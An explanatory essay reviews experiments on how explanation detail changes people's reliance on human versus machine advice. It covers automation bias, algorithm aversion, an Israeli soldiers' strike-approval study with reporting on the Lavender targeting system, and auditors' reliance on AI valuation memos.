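# How explanation detail changes reliance on machine and human advice

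## Advice, reliance and explanation: what the experiments measure

People who make decisions for a living now take recommendations from software as well as from colleagues. Since the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people treat the two sources, and people often treat them differently even when the wording is identical. A narrower question is what happens to that difference when the adviser also shows the basis for the recommendation.

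Suppose a county engineer must decide whether to close an old bridge to lorries, and either a human inspector or a monitoring program recommends closing it. Either source may send just a one-line recommendation, or add the same strain readings, photograph of a crack and explanation of why a crack in that place matters. The bridge and the recommendation are the same in all four versions. If engineers close the bridge more often in one version than in another, the cause must be the source, the amount of detail, or the way the two combine.

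Whether engineers follow the advice more often and whether they treat the inspector and the program alike are separate questions, and neither answer shows whether they close the bridges that need closing. Programs that recommend an action and leave the decision to a person are called decision-support systems. Some are used for far graver decisions than closing a bridge, as in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which concerns Israeli soldiers and strike recommendations.

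### Reliance and trust

Reliance is whether, or how far, a person's decision moves towards the advice they receive. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is an observable action, not a feeling. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

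People can rely on advice without trusting its source, or trust the source without relying on the advice. Someone may distrust a bank adviser but follow her proposal because it seems the best one available, or trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation as wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, whatever they think of it.

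In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Some participants checked the underlying evidence because their trust was low; one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A study that finds higher trust after an explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation increased reliance.

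Calibration is the match between a person's confidence in an adviser and the adviser's accuracy. An engineer who thinks a program is right nine times in ten is well calibrated if it is right that often. Calibration concerns belief, though, and people do not always act on their beliefs about a machine.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, and so repeating its errors. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows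 a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite what the other instruments show.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives counts for a flight task of this kind with 80 students. The task contained 100 events that called for a response. The aid stayed silent on six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet when asked afterwards, they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

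According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the unaided group outperformed the aided one. In the NASA report, this was true for events where the aid gave no signal, but over all 100 events the students with the aid gave more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68). A fairly reliable aid can raise the total and still cause errors that hardly anyone would make without it. Which effect matters more depends on how serious the consequences of missing an event are.

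Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice, or worse advice, from a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term for a narrower effect. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, became less willing to bet on it, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. Algorithm appreciation means giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a human. The term comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which reported the effect among laypeople making estimates and forecasts.

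Researchers have since extended the word "aversion" well beyond its first use, so two papers can both report aversion but have measured different things. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions from the literature in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. Some require that the algorithm be recognisably better than the alternative, and others count any general disapproval of algorithms. Filiz and colleagues use a strict definition, under which people show aversion only when they reject an algorithm they know to be superior. Some studies with no human adviser for comparison apply the term to any rejection of correct machine advice.

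The human-machine gap, a less loaded quantity, is the difference in how much people rely on the same advice when they think it came from a human and when they think it came from a machine. An experiment can measure this gap only if it includes both conditions.

### The judge-advisor design

Most of these experiments use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. The judge alone decides whether to change the first estimate.

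With numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a judge first says 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Researchers commonly set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is very sensitive to small changes when the two are close. For example, a judge who receives the advice 140 and moves from 139 to 140 scores 1 for a change of one unit.

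Logg and colleagues used the design with 202 people who guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and the rest read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

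The 0.45 is informative because it can be compared with the human version. People give too little weight to nearly all advice. They typically move 30 to 35% of the way towards it, although someone who hears one randomly chosen person's estimate would usually do better to move halfway. A weight of 0.3 on a machine's advice may therefore reflect only ordinary attachment to one's own first answer. That attachment also helps to reconcile the two papers with opposite names, because Dietvorst and colleagues had participants in most of their studies choose between the model's forecasts and their own, whereas Logg and colleagues mainly compared two outside advisers. And in the control groups of the 2015 experiments, where nobody had seen the model err, participants chose the model more often than their own forecasts.

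Reliance also depends on which human source the machine is compared with. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate the number of people in a photograph. They attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people, and only that label differed. In their first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.11 higher for the algorithm. This gap may not hold when the human advice comes from a specialist rather than a crowd of strangers.

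In their third experiment, the same researchers made half of the advice bad by giving twice the true number. Participants gave bad advice less weight from both sources, by about 0.11 for the crowd and more than 0.14 for the algorithm. The gap in weight between the two sources can therefore depend on the quality of the advice.

### Right advice and wrong advice

When a decision is yes-or-no, researchers cannot measure how far a person moves toward the advice, so they measure the switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Many studies also report an agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice, but agreement is a poor sign of reliance. An engineer who had already decided to close a bridge will agree with a program that recommends closure, whether or not the program influenced her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody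 can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice.

Neither rate takes account of whether the advice was correct. Once it does enter, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Schemmer and colleagues combine this table with the judge-advisor design and keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree. They then compute two shares:

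- Of all the wrong first answers that met right advice, how many did the person correct? They call this relative AI reliance.
- Of all the right first answers that met wrong advice, how many did the person keep? They call this relative self-reliance.

Someone who always follows the machine's advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and the scores are reversed for someone who never follows it. To score high on both, a person must be able to tell good advice from bad, which is the ability researchers mean by appropriate reliance.

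The team tested the measures on about 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A text classifier gave them advice, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group saw only the classifier's verdict. The other also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict highlighted in the text. With the highlighting, participants corrected 38.9% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, compared with 29.6% without it. They kept 69.5% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 71.9% in the other group, a difference well within chance. Although the explanation changed behaviour, ratings of trust hardly differed (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

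Suppose there were 100 cases in which the advice was right and the participant wrong, and 100 in which the reverse was true. Without highlighting, participants who saw the advice would correct about 30 wrong answers and abandon about 28 right ones. With highlighting, they would correct 39 and abandon 31. The improvement is modest and the evidence for it is thin, since the rise in corrected answers only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The task was also very hard. Participants on their own did little better than chance, and it is difficult to recognise bad advice on a subject one knows almost nothing about.

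Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this design has a drawback, because asking for a first answer changes the task. People tend to stay near their first answer, and earlier research suggests that deciding first makes them less likely to follow wrong advice. In many workplaces, the recommendation is already on the screen when the person starts to think. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, of which 20 asked for a first answer and 20 recruited novices. Laboratory studies may well underestimate over-reliance in settings where nobody records a first answer.

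### What an adviser can disclose

"Explanation" loosely covers several kinds of information. Explainable AI refers to methods and interface features that show people why a system gave an output. A human adviser can disclose the same kinds of information, and explanation detail means how much the system or adviser discloses.

The adviser can share the input data, such as the strain readings from the bridge. It can also explain its recommendation for a particular case, such as this crack in this girder under this load. Computer scientists call that a local explanation, and the highlighted words in the hotel reviews are an example. A global explanation describes the general method the adviser uses to get from data to a recommendation in any case. Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants a little of this. They said that the model drew on hundreds of past students and used the same data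 the participants would see. They also said it had been "put together by thoughtful analysts", which promotes the model more than it describes the method. The adviser can also state its confidence in the present recommendation ("80% sure") or report its testing record, meaning how often it has been right before. Filiz and colleagues stated such records outright, with a 70% chance of success for the algorithm and 60% for the human experts.

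The engineer can learn from a testing record how often the program is right, but not which of its answers are wrong. If she knows only that it is right 76% of the time, and she would be right 60% of the time on her own, her best policy is to follow it every time, even when it is wrong. Stated confidence can help her identify the doubtful cases if the figures are accurate, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe language models as still unable to supply such figures reliably. Input data and reasons can expose a particular mistake to someone able to interpret them, but may simply impress others. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and followed more wrong advice as a result.

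If the "detailed" version of an explanation adds the readings, the reasons and the testing record all at once, researchers can't tell which of them produced an effect. The human and machine explanations also need to contain the same kind of detail. If an experiment compares an inspector's reasons for advice about a particular bridge with a general account of how the program works, any difference in reliance could come from the source, the kind of detail, or both.

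### How detail can close the gap

Suppose now that an experimenter has done all this properly and finds that engineers follow the inspector more than the program when the basis is brief, and follow both equally when it is detailed. Several different things could have happened. The percentages in this table are invented, and each gives the share of recommendations that engineers follow:

| Invented case | Inspector, brief | Program, brief | Inspector, detailed | Program, detailed |
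|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the program rises | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Reliance on the inspector falls | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both change | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

In every row the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to zero, so a statistical test of whether detail changes the gap would give the same estimate each time. In the top row, detail increases reliance on the program. In the middle row, it leaves reliance on the program unchanged and reduces reliance on the inspector by a third, perhaps because her reasons looked weaker on paper than the engineers had assumed. In the bottom row, average reliance stays at 50%, so a researcher who pooled the two advisers would conclude that detail had no effect.

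An experiment with no human adviser provides data for only the two program columns. It would show a rise of 20 points, no change, or a rise of 10, but could not measure the gap in any of the three cases.

These numbers don't measure whether the engineers decided better. In the top row, engineers follow 40 of the program's 100 recommendations when the basis is brief and 60 when it is detailed. Suppose that 70 of the 100 are right (this figure is also invented) and that with the brief version the engineers follow 30 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. They then decide correctly 50 times, because they also reject 20 wrong recommendations. With the detailed version, they follow 20 more. If all 20 are right, correct decisions rise to 70. If all 20 are wrong, correct decisions fall to 30. If ten are right and ten are wrong, the total stays at 50, although the engineers follow 50% more recommendations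 than before.

Gains and losses from explanations can cancel in practice. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations that state the outcome the system predicts. In their preliminary results, participants who saw these explanations followed correct recommendations somewhat more often but overrode fewer of the incorrect ones (29.1%), and accuracy did not change.

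Other experiments have found small gains or none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's readiness to override wrong advice. The confidence interval for the combined effect only just excludes zero. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence in their answers had risen. Both figures were far below the 76% accuracy that the researchers had told them the AI had achieved.

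## Israeli soldiers and strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The soldiers had to decide whether to approve military strikes, a much graver choice than the engineer's. Ryan Shandler, who works on cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, wrote the article with Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, who teach law and political science at the University of Haifa.

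The soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. It disappeared when the soldiers had more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026) summarises these results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* and warns that they come from a single study with clear limitations.

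### Human officers and a replica of a targeting system

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a planned study in which soldiers would make simulated decisions using intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The researchers thought soldiers might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limitations and about who would be held responsible for its mistakes.

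For the machine version, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system already in military use. Other experiments on advice have used hotel reviews and photographs of crowds, which are far removed from an officer's work. A soldier may well take a familiar-looking targeting screen more seriously than a line of text beginning "an algorithm recommends". The realism was limited to the screen, though, because the strikes were imaginary and the soldiers knew it.

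Approval is a form of agreement, so by itself it is a poor sign of reliance. But if soldiers are randomly assigned to see one source or the other, those who would approve a given strike whoever recommended it appear in both groups at about the same rate, so the difference in approval between the groups reflects the source.

The human source in this comparison was an intelligence officer, who has training and access to secret material and belongs to the same army as the soldier reading the assessment. This is a stronger source than the crowds of laypeople in the experiments of Logg and colleagues and Bogert and colleagues, whose advice counted for less than an algorithm's. Soldiers may have been wary of the program, or they may have had great confidence in their colleagues. A third group that received the same intelligence with no source attached would help to separate these explanations.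 If its approval rate matched that of the program group, the gap would come from confidence in human officers, not wariness of the program.

To explain the wider gap at high collateral damage, Shereshevsky points to earlier research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. That reluctance could have more than one cause. A soldier may assume that a human officer has thought about the families in the building, while a program has only counted them. Or she may worry about blame, because if a strike kills many civilians, following an experienced officer's advice is easier to defend than following a score on a screen.

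The researchers call the result algorithmic aversion. Under the strict definition that Filiz and colleagues use, it would count as aversion only if the soldiers had known that the program was better than the officers. If the officers were more accurate, preferring them would be sensible. The result can be described neutrally as a human-machine gap in favour of humans.

Shereshevsky also writes that the experiment produced no evidence of automation bias, which legal scholars often assume will lead people to approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny. The finding does count against one version of that worry, that soldiers defer to software more than to a colleague. In the aviation research, however, automation bias meant following a wrong instruction that one could have caught, as Skitka's students did despite their accurate gauges. Suppose soldiers approve eight out of ten faulty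 recommendations from human officers and six out of ten from a program. They favour the humans, so they show algorithm aversion, but they still approve most of the program's mistakes. To rule out automation bias in this sense, researchers have to include faulty recommendations and give soldiers the means to spot them.

### How much the added detail explains

The article's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, attributes the narrower gap to "explainable AI" features and describes them as reducing aversion. Shereshevsky goes further in his own summary, writing that the added information "eliminated the gap between the groups". The abstract's wording is safer because finding no significant difference doesn't show that the difference is zero, only that any remaining difference was too small for the experiment to detect.

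A rough calculation shows how large a gap could have gone undetected. It assumes that the 2,015 soldiers were split evenly among four groups (human or program, brief or detailed), that each made one yes-or-no decision, and that about half approved. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be about six percentage points either way, so a true gap of five points could appear as zero. The effect of explanation detail is the change in the gap between the brief and detailed versions, and the margin for that change would be nearly nine points. The margins would be narrower if each soldier judged several scenarios.

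Whether the change can be attributed to detail depends on how the researchers assigned it. If they randomly assigned both the source and the amount of detail within one experiment, the groups would on average differ in nothing else, and any change in the gap beyond sampling error would be an effect of the detail. If instead everyone in the first experiment saw the brief version and everyone in the second saw the detailed one, the source could still have been randomly assigned within each experiment, so each gap would be valid. But comparing the two gaps would mean comparing different groups of soldiers, perhaps recruited months apart and shown different scenarios. In wartime, opinions about military AI could shift in that time for reasons unrelated to the amount of detail.

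The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary fit either design, so the evidence that the source mattered is stronger than the evidence that more detail reduced its effect. Even with full randomisation, "more detailed information" could include several things, such as the underlying intelligence and an account of how the system weighed it, and the human officers' assessments may not have gained the same detail as the program's.

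If detail did close the gap, that would be weak evidence that the gap came from lack of information rather than fear of blame. A soldier who mistrusts the program because she can't see what its recommendation is based on should mind less once she sees the intelligence. A soldier who fears being blamed for trusting a machine has less reason to change her mind, because the recommendation still comes from a machine. The evidence is weak because source data could also ease the fear of blame. An officer could tell an inquiry that she acted on the intercepted call and the photograph, and not mention the program.

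As with the bridge inspector, the gap might also close because the human officers' written reasons look thinner than soldiers had assumed. Detail can be said to reduce aversion whether soldiers approve more of the program's recommendations or fewer of the officers', but the difference is grave because the first leads to more strikes and the second to fewer.

### More approvals or better ones

A strike recommendation can be wrong in two ways. The person or building may not be a lawful military target, as when an analyst mistakes a civilian for a fighter. Or the target may be lawful, but the expected harm to civilians may be excessive in relation to the military advantage, which the law of war also forbids. Facts can settle the first question, at least in principle, but the second requires judgement, and careful officers may disagree about it.

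An approval rate doesn't measure either kind of mistake. All figures in the table below are invented. A program recommends 1,000 strikes, 900 sound and 100 faulty, and the last two rows show two ways soldiers might respond to the same added detail.

| Invented case | Sound strikes approved | Faulty strikes approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief recommendation | 540 | 60 | 60% |
| Detail makes soldiers more willing overall | 720 | 80 | 80% |
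| Detail also helps them spot faults | 760 | 40 | 80% |

If soldiers approved 80% of the human officers' recommendations throughout, the human-machine gap in approval rates would fall from 20 points to zero in both detailed cases. But one of those cases has 20 more faulty strikes than the brief version and the other has 20 fewer, so a researcher with only the approval rates could not tell which had occurred.

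In the top row of the table, aversion alone leads soldiers to reject 40% of the recommendations. They reject sound and faulty ones at the same rate, so they approve fewer faulty strikes, but one in ten of the strikes they approve is still faulty. Someone mainly concerned about civilian deaths might still want to keep this aversion, since 60 faulty strikes are better than 80. A commander worried about enemy fighters escaping would see the 360 sound recommendations the soldiers rejected as a serious loss.

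According to the abstract, the explainable features also promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the program's recommendations. If so, the last row better describes what happened. But thoughtfulness is hard to measure, since soldiers might take longer or report more certainty without catching more mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people became more confident after reading an explanation, but their accuracy did not change.

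A direct test would put faults into the scenarios. For instance, the screen might attribute a phone to a militant while the source data showed that the phone had changed hands a week earlier. Researchers could then compare how many soldiers rejected the strike with and without the data in view. Whether harm is excessive has no established correct answer, but researchers could still check for consistency by holding the target's value constant and seeing whether approval falls as expected civilian deaths rise. If detail made soldiers more sensitive to such differences, that would support the claim of better judgement much more strongly than a smaller gap can.

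### Lavender, the Gospel and the 20-second approvals

In 2024, intelligence officers spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, about Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They described soldiers who seemed quite willing to take the machine's advice.

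According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting, Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives from data such as their social media connections. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how many of those characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. The training data also included some civil defence workers, whose habits may resemble those of militants. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was about 90% accurate. If that figure described the people on the list, around 3,700 of the 37,000 did not belong there.

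The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets rather than people. Tal Mimran, who manages the International Law Forum at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, described it to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, as the final stage of a chain. A system called the Alchemist collects information, and another called Fire Factory sorts it into possible threats and targets before it reaches the Gospel.

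Analysts at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, advised caution about the larger claims about the Gospel. To create targets by itself, the system would have to take in data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, match it with existing records and produce a profile that a commander could act on. The analysts thought this might be technically feasible, but doubted that any military would trust a system with such a broad role in combat.

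The 20-second figure comes from an officer quoted in The Conversation, who told +972 that he "would invest 20 seconds for each target" and described himself as a rubber stamp. Another officer, whom Common Dreams quotes as B., spoke of "just a few seconds". The check was mainly to confirm that the target was male. It could catch cases where the system had picked a woman, but not a male civil defence worker or any other man the system had wrongly scored as a militant.

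Early in the war, according to Common Dreams, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to find out in any depth why the program had picked a name, or look at the intelligence it had used. So at least part of the basis for a recommendation existed, but officers could approve a name without looking at that information. An experimenter can put source data directly in front of a soldier, but officers in a targeting room may have to open it themselves and may not have time.

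The IDF disputes this account. It said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It defended its procedures again in September 2026, after the film *NAZA* accused it of handing its discretion over to AI. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that air force operations staff and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions. The newspaper had also reported that the IDF does not intend any figure it sets for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official to trigger automatic approval.

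Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes these accounts as partly consistent, and says the dispute is about what happens after the machine's initial assessment. An officer's 20-second check of a name may have been one step in a longer process. He may also have been the last person to consider whether the man was a militant, while everyone after him dealt with the weapon, the timing and the expected damage. Both accounts could be true, because the IDF's statement about independent examinations covers what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did under pressure, with a long list of names. Records of how long each reviewer spent on a target, and how often reviewers rejected one, would help settle the matter more than further statements from either side.

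Even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, it does not contradict the experiment. Nobody reported how long the same officers spent on names suggested by human analysts. If they also spent 20 seconds on each of those, they checked human and machine recommendations equally hastily. An officer who adopts a list under a standing approval is obeying his superiors, and may privately think the program unreliable. The press reports describe the level of checking in one wartime operation, whereas the experiment compared soldiers' reliance on two sources when they were free to choose.

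Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The officers were anonymous and few, and people troubled by what they have done are probably more likely than others to speak to a journalist. The experiment had many more participants and a proper comparison, but those soldiers knew researchers would look at their answers. Reports of AI targeting in Gaza were already public by the time the team described its plan, so some participants may have learned that scepticism was the respectable response and shown more of it towards the program than they would at work.

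### Tempo, orders and repeated decisions

By the army's count, Israeli forces struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice their total for all 51 days of the 2014 conflict. Ben Daniel (2026) cites the figure in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay that condemns the campaign as genocide. That is roughly 430 targets a day, or one every three and a half minutes. Not all of them came from AI systems, and many people shared the work, but a soldier answering a survey doesn't face anything like that volume of targets.

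The IDF accepts that time matters. During the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, a vehicle carrying hostages and soldiers got stuck, and the military had only minutes to protect them. IDF sources told The Jerusalem Post that there were more mistakes involving nearby civilians than if the operation had gone to plan. This was an extreme case with no evident connection to an AI recommendation, but reading the basis for any recommendation takes time. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working eight hours a day would need about 26 working days to review a list of 37,000. At ten minutes a name, which is still short for a decision to kill someone, the same list would take more than two years without a day off.

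Orders and political pressure are also hard to reproduce in a survey. Ben Daniel retells an Israeli newspaper account in which, two days into the war, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded to know why it was not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets." A lower-ranking officer who keeps rejecting recommendations under such pressure may have to justify himself to his superiors, while a survey participant can reject every strike without answering to anyone.

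Repetition may also have weakened the checks. B. spoke of checks that officers made "at first", which suggests that they checked less carefully as the work went on. One would expect this if a system is usually right, because someone who has checked fifty recommendations and found nothing wrong will look less hard at the next fifty. Tiredness gives them a further reason to rely on the program. Participants in short experiments are mostly near the start of this process, when the program is new to them and they are still alert.

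Some omissions could instead make the survey overestimate reliance. The soldiers in the experiment were more reluctant to follow the program when more imaginary civilians stood to die, and their reluctance could be stronger with real lives at stake. The participants were also military personnel in general, and the researchers found that trust varied with individual predispositions. People who approve strikes for a living may be more sceptical of the software than other soldiers because they have seen it fail, or less sceptical because they have grown used to it.

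Officers who are wary of machine advice can apply that caution only if they know a machine is involved. The soldiers in the experiment were told the source of the advice. Intelligence reports delivered to senior Israeli leaders, however, did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived, according to the NZ Herald, so a leader could not tell human analysis from a program's output. If an analyst passes on a program's suggestion under his own name, the next person in the chain may give it the extra trust that the soldiers gave to human officers. The preference for human advice that the researchers measured would then make the machine's recommendation more likely to be accepted.

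AI may influence a decision before anyone is asked to approve it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander. An officer can carefully examine the highlighted building and all the data behind the recommendation without learning which other buildings the system passed over. Soldiers in an experiment face the same limit, because someone else has already chosen the scenario.

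Shereshevsky considers the speed and scale of these systems a more profound risk than how soldiers respond to any one recommendation, though he presents this as a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding. The law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one, and in the past armies often could not find them all. He imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI system that identifies 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If officers approved 90% of the human-found targets and only half of the AI system's, they would approve 90 strikes from the first source and more than 9,000 from the second, despite a strong aversion to the AI system.

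Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether armies would bomb much less without such systems. Ben Daniel reports that Netanyahu went on to say "Bring down buildings" in his reply to his chief of staff.

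## Auditors and specialist reports

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, and some of the figures they check are forecasts. For example, a bank estimates how many of its loans will go bad, and an insurer estimates what it will pay out in claims. Auditors often lack the expertise to produce such estimates, so their firms employ valuation specialists. The firms are also building AI systems to take over some of that work. An auditor may therefore get the same advice from a colleague or a program, and that advice often contradicts the figure the client prefers.

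Commerford, Dennis and colleagues found in *Man Versus Machine* (2022) that auditors gave advice less weight when it came from their firm's AI system. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives figures for 170 audit seniors, who rank below managers, at the four largest audit firms. The seniors worked on the accounts of a fictional bank whose earnings were $28 million too high by the audit firm's estimate.

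When the bank had used a uniform, structured method to make its estimate, the auditors proposed an average correction of $19.81 million if the contrary evidence came from human specialists and $11.20 million if it came from the AI system. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the averages were $22.13 million and $19.94 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditors seem to have discounted the AI system's evidence mainly when the bank's estimate looked well supported. But that contrast is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16) if the analysis includes 29 people who answered check questions wrongly.

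### The claims reserve

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, asked whether a fuller explanation would close this gap. They randomly assigned 98 audit managers, who averaged almost seven years' experience, to four groups that differed in the source and the amount of detail. The soldiers' experiment may not have randomized both.

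The managers worked on the audit of a fictional car and property insurer. Its claims reserve, the money it sets aside for claims it expects to pay, was $560 million. The audit firm's specialist estimated that it should be $588 million. The figures differed because management and the specialist disagreed about how much people would drive after the pandemic, and more driving brings more accidents. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level because many people would keep working from home. The specialist expected it to recover to 10% below. The $28 million difference exceeded the audit's materiality threshold, the size at which an error starts to matter to people who use the accounts.

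After reading both sides, each manager proposed an adjustment to the reserve. An adjustment of zero meant accepting the client's figure, and $28 million meant adopting the specialist's. Dividing the adjustment by $28 million gives a measure similar to the weight of advice, but it starts from the client's estimate instead of the manager's own. A small adjustment could therefore mean that the manager doubted the specialist or that the client's management had made a good case.

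Half the design attributed the specialist's memo to the firm's "internal valuation group" and half to its "Valuation System", a proprietary AI program. The wording was otherwise the same. Both the brief and the detailed memo described the actuarial technique, which projects how the claims from each accident year will grow, and both gave the forecast of 10% below normal. The detailed memo added about 200 words with five reasons for the forecast:

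- Governments would go on lifting restrictions.
- Too few employers would keep home working to hold travel at its pandemic low.
- Use of public transport was still 35% below normal, which put more people in cars.
- Daily air travellers had risen from about 109,000 in April 2020 to 1.2 million in March 2021.
- Sales of recreational vehicles and visits to parks had gone up.

Even the brief memo gave more than a verdict. The extra detail consisted of reasons and data for a single disputed assumption. If it made managers more willing to rely on the AI program, it did so without explaining how the program worked.

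### Four averages and what they can support

The table gives the average adjustment in each group, in millions of dollars.

| | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Human specialists** | 19.20 (23 managers) | 15.74 (24 managers) |
| **AI system** | 12.76 (23 managers) | 16.66 (28 managers) |
| **Human-machine gap** | 6.44 | −0.92 |

With the brief memo, managers moved 69% of the way to the human specialists' figure and 46% of the way to the system's. With the detailed memo, they moved 56% of the way to the specialists' figure and 60% of the way to the system's. Reliance on the system rose and reliance on the human specialists fell, leaving the two roughly equal. The average adjustment across both sources hardly changed ($15.98 million with the brief memo and $16.24 million with the detailed one), so pooling them would have hidden both changes.

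The gap with the brief memo is the best-supported result (t = 2.06, one-tailed p = 0.02). A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The more usual two-tailed p-value would be about 0.04. The gap with the detailed memo was not significant (two-tailed p = 0.76).

The evidence that detail changed the gap is weaker. The interaction between source and detail, which tests for that change, had a one-tailed p of 0.05, or about 0.09 two-tailed. Even with one-tailed tests, neither the rise in reliance on the system (p = 0.10) nor the fall in reliance on the human specialists (p = 0.13) reached the usual threshold. The paper's abstract presents both as findings, but each could be due to chance.

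Commerford and Holman also rely on a planned contrast, which they describe as strong support for the whole pattern (F = 4.19, p = 0.04). In a planned contrast, researchers choose in advance how much each group's average counts. Here the human specialists' brief memo counted +1, the system's brief memo −1, and both detailed memos zero. With those weights, the contrast tests the brief-memo gap again (2.06 squared is about 4.2), and the detailed groups affect only the estimate of how much managers vary.

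The researchers also checked that little variation between the groups remained after accounting for the contrast (p = 0.95). The four averages are very close to the prediction, but with about 25 managers per group, other patterns also fit the data well, including one in which detail increases reliance on the system but doesn't change reliance on the human specialists.

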